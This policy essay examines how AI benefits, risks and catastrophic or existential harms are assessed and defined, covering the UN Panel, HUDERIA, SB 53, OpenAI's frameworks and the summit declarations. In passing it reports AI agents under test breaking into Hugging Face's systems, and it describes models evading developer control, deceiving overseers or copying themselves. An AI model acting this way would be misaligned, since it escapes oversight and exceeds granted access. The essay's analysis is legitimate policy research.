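In the Compact, member states asked for "impact, risk and opportunity assessments" without saying how the three differ. An eye-screening programme in southern India illustrates all three. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Hospitals and clinics in Tamil Nadu have screened more than 600,000 patients for this damage, using an algorithm developed with Google that examines photographs of the eye. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had specialists grade a random sample of 4,537 photographs and compared those grades with the algorithm's.

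An *impact* is an effect measured against what would have happened otherwise. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease to a specialist. That number includes many patients whose disease would have been found without the algorithm, because ophthalmologists at the large hospitals examined every patient anyway. The impact on blindness is the number of people who can see today but would have gone blind without the algorithm, which the study did not measure.

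A *risk* is a possible harm with a likelihood and a severity. Here the harm is that the algorithm clears someone whose sight is in danger. In the sample, it failed to refer 3.7% of the patients with sight-threatening disease. If the sample is typical, the algorithm missed about 2,200 such patients among the 600,000, though a doctor may have caught some of them.

An *opportunity* is a possible benefit that depends on conditions. A health ministry in another country could install the same software, but its patients would keep their sight only if the cameras worked, a clinic had room for them and somebody paid for the treatment. An assessor should state these conditions and how likely they are to hold, as she would state the likelihood of a harm.

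Impacts, risks and opportunities fall on different people at different times. An impact falls on people whom researchers can in principle find and count, although a count from one country may not hold in another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. Opportunities tend to reach well-equipped places first, and often take a long time to arrive. Factories had electricity decades before it made them clearly more productive, because their owners first had to redesign them. A risk can fall on people who never used the product, such as women depicted in deepfake pornography, and an AI-enabled pandemic would reach countries where hardly anyone uses AI. Slow harms are easy to miss. Half of untreated eyes with the most advanced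 retinopathy go blind within five years, so a one-year follow-up would record many untreated patients as unharmed.

### Two releases with the same expected harm

Likelihood and severity together don't settle how bad a risk is. In an invented example, a government has to decide whether to allow the release of two AI models, each of which would save 5,000 lives a year through earlier diagnoses and better drugs. One is a health chatbot whose wrong advice kills about 1,000 people every year. The other is a biology model that kills nobody unless someone uses it to start a pandemic, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. Both models have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year.

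| Lives saved minus lives lost in a year | Health chatbot | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Median | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Worst case | 4,000 | −9,995,000 |

The biology model and the chatbot are equally good on their mean results. The biology model is better on the median, which is the result in a typical year, but the chatbot is far better in the worst case.

The median is the hardest of these measures to defend, because it would still be 5,000 if the pandemic killed a billion people. But it is close to what people experience. A regulator who watched the biology model for 50 years would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no deaths. The worst case ignores probability, so a government that relied on it alone could approve very little. Refusing the biology model also has a worst case, which is a natural pandemic for which the model would have helped to find a vaccine. The mean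 gives every death the same weight, which is a strong argument in its favour.

The calculation of the mean, however, assumes that nobody learns anything after the release. The chatbot's victims show up in the first year, so the developer can respond. If the developer halves the yearly deaths from the second year on, the chatbot kills 5,500 people in ten years. The biology model's expected toll stays at about 10,000, because the model may give no warning before the disaster and a correction afterwards can't undo the deaths. Once the assessor allows for learning, the mean favours the chatbot too. If the developer has published the biology model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even a near miss would come too late, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

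Ten million deaths at once would also do damage that 1,000 deaths a year would not, because hospitals, food supplies and governments could fail together. The mean is also sensitive to errors in a small probability. Suppose the assessors think the yearly chance of the pandemic is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The expected toll is then 5,050 deaths a year, slightly more than the number of lives the model saves.

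### The Panel's evidence on benefits

The Panel promises a "balanced" analysis in its July report, and defines this as "a commitment to evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". The definition is sensible because it concerns how the members treat data and doesn't promise equal space to benefits and harms. But the word "empirical" is a problem, because there are data on benefits that people already enjoy and none on a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

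The Panel's leading example from science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use them. These figures measure output and use. The Panel also says that AlphaFold accelerated drug design and vaccine development, but it does not say by how much, which an impact figure would have to include.

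The evidence is better for breast cancer, although the Panel says only that radiologists have used AI to detect it earlier and gives no figure. The Panel cites MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. These are impacts in the strict sense because the women screened without AI show what would have happened otherwise. It is less clear whether AI support left the women better off. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% rarer in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

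The Panel does give numbers for the Indian programme, which had no comparison group. It writes that AI helped to screen over 600,000 people, and it credits AI and an existing care network with "saving thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness". That may well be true, since 2.8% of the readable photographs in the sample showed the most advanced stage of the disease, which would mean more than 16,000 patients. But Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or its sister company Verily, measured the algorithm's accuracy, not who received treatment or kept their sight. They also report that the algorithm referred all 146 patients in the sample who had severe retinopathy, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, or some 450 people among the 22,200. The Panel mentions neither these qualifications nor the 3.7% of sight-threatening cases that the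 algorithm did not refer.

The Panel also reports that an assistant in a national health app reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients by likely diagnosis, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The Panel doesn't name the assistant, but it cites a trade-magazine article about one that runs on GigaChat, a model from Sberbank, the bank that employs Panel member Andrei Neznamov. The figure may be right, but readers need to know where it comes from to judge it.

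The Panel is more convincing on the conditions for benefits. It finds that gains from AI in science, health, education and agriculture are "real but conditional", and that in health they have appeared where referral, clinical capacity and follow-up care already existed. Benefits also depend on how a tool is designed. In the Turkish school trial, another group of students had a tutor that offered hints instead of answers. During practice sessions they improved by 127%, far more than the students with the ordinary chatbot, and their later setback was smaller. Mistranslation can make a useful tool dangerous. The Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

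The Panel writes only that catastrophic outcomes "may" follow, without giving a probability, a number of victims or a period. It does give figures for single steps. For example, the best models in 2026 reproduced known software flaws in 83.1% of the tasks on one benchmark, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The Panel's statement that the potential benefits are "enormous" has no number either, so it isn't hiding anything, and an invented probability would be worse than none. But a minister who skims the summary will find 200 million protein structures among the benefits and only the word "may" for catastrophe, and is likely to remember the number. The Panel could reduce this imbalance without any probability by describing how many people each scenario could affect, how long the harm would last and whether it could be undone.

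### Human rights impact assessment and HUDERIA

Human rights lawyers already describe harms in this way. In a human rights impact assessment, a company or public authority works out how a project would affect people's rights, such as privacy or equal treatment, and what to do about it. The most detailed version for AI is HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes the four-element method as voluntary guidance, which users may adapt or apply in part. For example, a welfare office could use it to assess a model that picks out benefit claims for investigation.

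1. *Context-based risk analysis.* The office's team describes the system's purpose and the people it may affect. It looks for risk factors in the setting, in the system's design and in the way staff will use it, such as training data that reflect past discrimination. For each possible harm it estimates the scale (how serious the harm is), the scope (how many people it affects, and for how long), the reversibility and the probability. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. The team then does a triage, to spare low-risk systems the remaining work and to decide whether anyone should build this one. It asks "zero questions", including whether an existing process would do the job better, what marginal risk AI adds, and whether the effects are fair across groups.
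2. *Stakeholder engagement.* The team considers what its own members' backgrounds may cause them to overlook, and consults claimants, especially those who have little influence over the system.
3. *Risk and impact assessment.* The team works out how each harm would come about and revises its estimates. A payment stopped by mistake is a nuisance to a claimant with savings, but one without savings may lose her home.
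4. *Mitigation plan.* The best option is to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position. Compensation is the last resort. The team also considers how claimants can complain and obtain a remedy.

Afterwards the office repeats the review when the system or its surroundings change.

An assessor of catastrophic risk would probably overlook the claimant who loses her home, because the harm falls on one person and doesn't add to the total of expected deaths. An office using HUDERIA would find her, ask her what went wrong and owe her an answer. HUDERIA also covers harms that become large only in combination, since the team has to ask what happens when other offices use similar systems.

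HUDERIA is less useful for catastrophes. Users start from a system with a purpose and a setting, but a frontier model has thousands of purposes, and the person who misuses it is not a stakeholder anyone can consult. Restoring and compensating people is possible only if they are alive and courts are working. The triage is a more serious problem, because the Council of Europe allows users to skip the remaining elements if the impacts they have identified are "insignificant or unlikely". A pandemic with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unlikely, so a team that followed this wording could skip the rest of the assessment for the biology model and spend months on the chatbot. A catastrophe assessment would concentrate on improbable harms of extreme severity, where HUDERIA allows users to stop. Assessors need both methods, and exempting irreversible mass harm from the triage would be a fairly simple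 repair.

Some civil-society groups wanted the Panel to build on this tradition. ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* asked the Panel to write guidelines for human rights impact assessments and to examine whether AI is the best means to a given end and proportionate to it. The Panel's July report recognises such assessments as established tools for identifying and mitigating risks, but it covers them only briefly and offers no guidelines.

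### One assessment or several

The Panel covers benefits and harms in a single report, as the Assembly asked. Critics of combined assessments worry about false balance, where giving benefits and harms similar space suggests that they are similarly important. The Panel's report has a less obvious version of this problem, because the gains it reports and its warnings about loss of control concern different kinds of AI. AlphaFold, the eye-screening algorithm and the software that reads mammograms are all task-specific AI, and the Panel attributes the measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture to systems of this kind. The warnings concern AI agents built on general-purpose models. A government could ban every AI agent and keep the benefits of all three task-specific systems, so better eye care doesn't require accepting some danger of catastrophe. A reader who weighs "AI's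 benefits" against "AI's risks" may miss this. The relevant comparison is between the dangers of agents and the benefits of general-purpose models, for instance in writing and coding.

Benefits and harms also fall on different people. The chatbot kills 1,000 people each year and saves 5,000 others, so a net figure of 4,000 lives saved leaves out the deaths. The people who benefit usually don't compensate those who are harmed, even though economists sometimes point out that they could do so and still come out ahead. After a large enough catastrophe, they couldn't compensate them at all. HUDERIA provides a partial safeguard, because its users must ask whether a system is incompatible with human rights as well as whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

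Benefits and harms are also hard to weigh together when they have no common unit. The two invented releases were easy to compare because their benefits and harms were both counted in lives. The benefits the Panel considers are measured in protein structures, patients and hours saved, while the harms include abusive images, lost jobs and weakened democracies. Anyone who converts these into a single score has to decide, for example, how much privacy a life is worth. Scientists have no special authority to decide that, especially on a panel whose reports must be "non-prescriptive".

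These are good reasons against a single score, but they don't show that separate reports would be better. Suppose developers add a filter that makes their models refuse questions about dangerous viruses. Security officials who read only a report on risks will want the strictest possible filter. Health officials who read only a report on benefits will want a loose one, because vaccine researchers ask the same questions as terrorists. Whoever sets the filter will have no document that shows both effects. Separate reports also make it easy to forget that delay harms people. The Council of Europe tells HUDERIA's users to consider the opportunity cost of not proceeding, which for eye screening includes people who go blind while they wait.

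The best approach is probably a single document that reports benefits and harms separately. For a given decision about specific AI systems, assessors would list each benefit and harm in its own units, and state who is affected, over what period, and how reversible the effect is. They would give the worst case alongside the mean. Governments would then decide how much of one benefit to give up for another, or to avoid a harm, and citizens could see what their governments had decided.

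The Panel comes closest to this in its treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. It notes that these models let countries keep sensitive data at home and adapt a model to local needs, and that the producer can't cut off access. It also notes that developers have almost no means of preventing misuse after release, and that even the means available for closed models are "currently insufficient". The benefits and the harms both come from releasing the model, which nobody can reverse. But the Panel doesn't estimate how severe the misuse could be, so a government can see the possible benefits and harms but can't tell whether the benefits are worth the risk.

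## What counts as catastrophic or existential harm

Under California law, a harm can count as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures 51 people, while some researchers reserve the word for disasters that kill millions. A government needs to know which definition the assessor used to interpret a finding that a model poses "no catastrophic risk."

### Definitions with numbers

California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, obliges large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death of or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The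 harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

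The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The law covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. California's legislators gave no reason for 50 in the findings that open the bill. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment then replaced that threshold with California's definition, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education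 (RAISE) Act* shows. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but developers need one to know which risks they have to write about.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people die or suffer "grave injury", or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. To comply with the law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. A risk can therefore be catastrophic under one document and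 fall far below the threshold in the other. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

These numbers also imply that one death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million of damage under California's definition, and to roughly $100 million under OpenAI's definition of "severe harm."

Academic researchers have set the line higher still. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster that killed 10,000 people would not be a global catastrophe, but one that killed 10 million would. They did not specify an exact threshold between those figures.

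### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, contains no numbers. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on a model.

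This wording covers harms that California's leaves out, such as mass manipulation of voters. But two careful assessors can disagree about whether an effect is "significant", and neither can prove the other wrong. High-impact capabilities are also defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Taken literally, this definition means a model could stop posing a systemic risk because competitors had overtaken it, even if it could still help someone make a weapon.

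### Existential risk

Philosophers define existential risk by what humanity would lose. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom applied the term to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he changed the second half to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also qualify.

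Bostrom's and Ord's wordings differ in a way that could matter for AI. If an AI system killed all humans and then built its own civilisation, humanity's potential would be gone, but intelligent life from Earth would remain. Under Bostrom's later wording, whether this counts as existential harm depends on whether that civilisation is "desirable", which is a question about values that no test can settle.

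### Scale, speed and reversibility

The definitions differ mainly in how they treat a harm's scale, speed and reversibility. Scale is how many people the harm affects or how much it costs. Speed is how quickly it happens, which affects whether anyone has time to step in. Reversibility is whether people can recover afterwards.

| Definition | Scale | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | A single incident | Not used |
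| Severe harm (OpenAI) | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate harm is one way to qualify | Harm without a remedy is the other |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Significant and able to spread, no number | Not used | Not used |
| Existential risk (Bostrom, Ord) | The whole future of humanity | Not used | Must be permanent |

OpenAI considers speed and reversibility when deciding which capabilities to track most closely, but its framework does not include them in the definition of severe harm. One of its five criteria for tracking is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a slow harm can qualify if nobody could repair it. The other criteria are that the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way without frontier AI.

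California's "single incident" requirement is a rough proxy for how quickly harm occurs. The health chatbot in the earlier example, whose wrong advice kills about 1,000 people a year, would not qualify, because the patients die one at a time and bad medical advice isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Ten thousand AI frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion but might not qualify either. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident.

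### Loss of control is a condition

In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" for any situation where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The definition describes a condition and doesn't mention deaths, money or a period of time. How much harm follows depends on the circumstances. An agent that nobody can stop does little harm on an isolated computer but could do a great deal if it ran a power grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on such outside factors, including what a system is for and where it operates, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute.

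The amount of damage can be a poor guide to whether people still control an AI system. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Scientific American, the damage disclosed at first was limited to the intruder's access to several credentials and some internal datasets. But co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that the three conditions that could lead to loss of control had all been present in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A catastrophe can also happen without any loss of control, for example if a model follows a terrorist's instructions and helps to start a pandemic.

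Some organisations grade loss of control by severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* has a scale from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where the mechanisms for controlling them are fundamentally compromised. An AI agent could reach a high level on this scale without having hurt anyone.

AI companies use similar definitions. In its governance framework, OpenAI refers to an "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Google DeepMind (2025) refers to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Under California law, by contrast, a model that evades its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses could follow. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident", which developers must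 report, only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Three sudden disasters

Knowing the number of victims or the cost is often not enough to tell whether a definition applies. The table applies the definitions to three sudden disasters and one slow change.

| Case | California and New York | OpenAI's severe harm | EU systemic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that kills 60 people | Depends on the weapon and on who carried out the attack | No | Possibly | No |
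| A cyberattack that costs $2 billion and no lives | Only if the model acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control | No | Possibly | No |
| A pandemic that kills a million people | Yes, if a frontier model gave expert-level help with a weapon | Yes | Very probably | No |
| A slow loss of human influence | No | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, if it is permanent |

An attack that kills sixty people falls under California's definition if the attacker made nerve gas with expert-level help from a frontier model. It doesn't if the attacker used the same model to plan a truck bombing, because conventional explosives aren't on its list of weapons and a person carried out the attack. The legislators presumably wanted to single out weapons for which expert knowledge is the main obstacle, which is reasonable, but it means that the definition depends on AI's contribution as well as the harm.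 In the EU, the classification depends on whether the danger comes from the most advanced models' capabilities and could spread with them. The EU also has a category with a much lower threshold, the "serious incident", for which a single death is enough.

A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in losses may not count as catastrophic under California's definition. If a gang directs the model at every step, the attack doesn't meet the requirement that human oversight be absent, so it counts only if the model also evades control. If the model acts alone, the type of loss matters. Suppose the attack destroys $600 million of data and equipment, and the victim's shares fall by $1.4 billion. Only the $600 million counts, which is below California's threshold. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is about a hundred times the full $2 billion.

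A pandemic that killed a million people would be far above the numerical thresholds of both California and OpenAI, but California's definition might still not cover it. The law applies only to general-purpose models, so it excludes a specialised model that designs proteins, however dangerous that model is. The definition might also exclude a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory where scientists were using a frontier model for vaccine research, because nobody would have created or released a weapon. The pandemic would not be existential under any of the philosophical definitions, because it would kill about one person in 8,000 and humanity has recovered from worse.

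### The slow loss of human influence

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how a catastrophe could happen without an attack. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments automate their offices because it is faster. Each decision may be sensible, and each AI system may do what its owner wants. But economies and states have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and people lose influence as that need disappears. The changes reinforce one another, since whoever has economic power can influence politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", which would make it an existential catastrophe.

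California's definition excludes this scenario because it involves no single incident and perhaps no death or property damage. OpenAI's probably does too, because although the harm might be irremediable, the economy could be growing while it happened, and no test of a single model would measure it. The EU's phrase "the society as a whole" is broad enough to include the scenario, but an assessor would have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Even the Panel's definition of loss of control does not fit the scenario well, since each system might still obey its operator. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless classes the scenario as "gradual loss of control", and describes it as the work of many agents without one defining event.

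Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers such scenarios unlikely to unfold as described, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work and influence are likely to resist, and conflict can slow or reverse a trend. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that employers and governments will need people less. Assessors could look for evidence on this, for instance by asking whether a government that has automated its tax office could still run it with human staff.

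Jedlička also argues that major disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, not only from the AI itself. A war over who will control it could kill thousands before anyone had built it. California's definition would exclude these deaths, because no model would have done any of the things it lists.

### Does existential risk need its own category?

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* put catastrophic and existential risk in one category. Its definition of catastrophic risk "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". The 2025 version's definition of severe harm doesn't mention existential risk. Whether assessors should treat existential risk separately is disputed.

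The philosophical case for a separate category goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and have descendants for as long as the Earth remains habitable. Most people would say the opposite, because in a population of 8 billion the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths.

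Bostrom quantified this argument in 2013. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, about 10^16 people will be born in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times the death toll of the pandemic above.

This calculation counts people who will never be born as a loss. Many philosophers disagree, since there is nobody for whom never existing is worse. With 10^16 lives at stake, the calculation also makes almost any far-fetched story about extinction outweigh a well-documented danger to millions. But Bostrom has another argument that doesn't depend on future generations. People usually manage risks by trial and error, and they can't correct the error after an existential catastrophe, so even someone who cares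 only about people alive today has reason to treat such a risk differently.

Opponents of a separate category reply that it would not change how risks are tested or controlled. Testers would run the same experiment to find out if a model helps novices make a pathogen, whether they feared 60 deaths or 8 billion. Secure storage of model weights and limits on what agents may do also protect against disasters of any size. On this view, governments that deal with the precursors of ordinary catastrophes will also reduce existential risk, and they will avoid an argument about the distant future that divides people who otherwise agree.

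They also object that the category can't be tested. Calling a harm permanent is a claim about all future time, which nobody could confirm even after the event. Assessors would first have to agree on what humanity's potential is, and even then they couldn't observe its destruction the way they can observe whether a harm is spreading or whether a backup works.

The opponents are mostly right about collecting evidence, at least for sudden disasters. Their argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment, which has different precursors and remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the risk management for gradual disempowerment in how societies adopt AI and whether people's needs are met, rather than in the models themselves. Some safeguards against sudden disasters also make sense only for the very worst ones. For example, storing enough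 food to feed a remnant of humanity for years would be a waste of money if the worst possible pandemic killed a million people.

A single category also hides information that governments need when they decide how much to spend. If an assessor reports only that a risk exceeds the threshold of 50 deaths, a minister can't tell whether the worst case is 60 deaths or extinction. Assessors could use the same tests and incidents for catastrophic and existential harm and still report the worst case for each scenario, including what would stop people from recovering. These judgments are difficult, but researchers can find evidence for and against them, for example on whether a pathogen could reach isolated populations. The 40 members of the Panel could agree that they know of no way to recover from an outcome without agreeing on how much future generations matter.

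## Which catastrophic risks the international texts cover, and which they leave out

International texts on AI set no threshold in deaths or dollars for catastrophic harm. They use words such as "catastrophic", "severe", "serious" or just "risks", so an assessor has to decide whether those words cover an AI-enabled pandemic or the loss of control of an AI agent. Between 2023 and 2026, governments used the strongest words mostly in non-binding texts, with EU law the main exception.

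### The UN texts

Resolution 78/265 of March 2024, the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, focuses mainly on development and human rights. It lists risks such as discrimination, a wider digital divide and loss of privacy. It comes closest to catastrophic risk when it mentions accidents and threats from malicious actors. It encourages member states to manage risks throughout a system's life, with impact assessments "as appropriate". The resolution, which the United States drafted, covers only non-military AI and is not legally binding.

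Heads of state used much stronger language six months later. In paragraph 2 of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), they describe themselves as "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The sentence names no technology. New technologies come up later, for instance in Action 27, which in the adopted version, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, is a promise to "address the potential risks posed by their misuse". Under it, member states undertake to keep assessing the risks of military AI.

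The Compact is an annex to the same Pact, but its paragraphs on AI contain neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". Its strongest phrase is near the beginning, where member states recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". Four of the nine paragraphs that ITU reproduces (55 to 63) are about building the capacity to develop and use AI, mainly in developing countries, and none of the nine mentions weapons or large accidents. Paragraph 55(d) promotes "robust human oversight", which could cover loss of control but could also cover routine checks, such as a clerk reviewing an algorithm's decisions on benefit claims.

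An assessor can still argue that "risk" in paragraph 56(a) includes catastrophic risk. A general word normally covers extreme cases, and the governments that asked for risk assessments had just declared, in the same package, that catastrophic risks were rising. This argument is strong enough to permit the Panel to examine catastrophes, as it did in July when it warned of "catastrophic outcomes", but not to require it. A future Panel could write only about jobs and languages without violating the Compact.

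Resolution 79/325, which set up the Panel, is no more specific. The only word for harm in the Panel's task is "risks". The UN General Assembly also listed seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software, but did not include severe harm.

### What the military exclusion removes

The most restrictive clause of resolution 79/325 is in its preamble, where the Assembly confines both the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain" and rules out work on AI "for military purposes". These two limits do not always exclude the same systems. For example, a language model that a company built for office work has no military purpose, but it is hard to place in the non-military domain once an army installs it on its own network.

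The limit appears only in the resolution's preamble, which normally just helps readers interpret the rest of the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nonetheless treats the clause as an explicit limit. In its July report, the Panel leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons, and adds that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies is outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

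The mandate still covers terrorists and other private groups. The Panel reports studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. It also says the extent of this risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to an intentional pandemic, are poorly understood. The table applies the clause and the Panel's reading of it to several routes to catastrophe.

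| Route to catastrophe | Inside the Panel's mandate? |
|---|---|
| A terrorist group makes a pathogen with a model's help | Yes |
| An army's weapons programme does the same | No |
| A criminal gang's AI agents shut down a country's hospitals | Yes |
| An army's cyber unit shuts them down | No |
| A civilian intelligence service shuts them down | Unclear |
| A company loses control of an agent it is testing | Yes |
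| An army loses control of the same agent on its own network | No |
| An AI system wrongly reports a nuclear attack | No |
| A government tells companies to skip safety tests because it fears a rival's army | Unclear |

The exclusion removes the actors with the greatest means. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had far smaller means, and killed about a dozen people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. But AI probably helps a novice who knows no experts more than a laboratory that already employs them. The Panel may therefore have kept the more important part of the biological danger, if danger is measured by marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds.

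The same is not true of nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The Panel is not allowed to examine whether AI would make such a mistake more or less likely today, even though this is a question about catastrophic risk.

The exclusion limits the Panel's study of military use more than its study of what models can do. The Panel may review an experiment showing that a model helps novices grow a virus, since the result holds whoever later uses the model. It may also report that agents disobey instructions in civilian tests, and defence ministries can read those findings. It can't examine how military conditions change the risk, for example when commanders have minutes to decide, or keep a faulty system running because the enemy has one too. A wider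 mandate alone would not have solved this, because armed forces classify much of the evidence.

Rivalry between states is the hardest case because a military motive can shape how civilian companies behave. A government that fears another country's army might press its companies to skip safety tests on civilian models. An assessor who leaves out this motive will see that the companies were careless but not why. The Panel could study this pressure without assessing any weapons, and the wording of the resolution doesn't clearly prevent it.

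Governments discuss military AI elsewhere. The Assembly has addressed it in separate resolutions since December 2024, and government experts have been meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful, though a lawful weapon can still cause an accidental war. The Panel can't assess the military risks for these discussions.

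### How the summits' wording changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the oldest of the summit texts and contains their strongest statement about AI. In it, 28 countries and the EU recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named problems of controlling systems that behave in ways people did not intend. The signatories included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They assigned developers a strong responsibility for testing their systems but did not require them to do so.

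In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote of "severe" risks, a weaker word than "catastrophic", but they described more precise scenarios. In one, a model gives meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. In another, a model evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Like the Panel, the ministers were concerned with non-state actors having such weapons, not governments. They also wanted to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe without safeguards. Companies made their own safety commitments at the summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

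France renamed the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk there as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations presented in hotels around the city on their security threat work, and the Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Meanwhile, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

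The Paris summit's statement praises the earlier summits' role in AI safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but otherwise contains little on dangers from advanced models. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement doesn't even mention the Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, complained that the statement ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley about systems smarter than humans.

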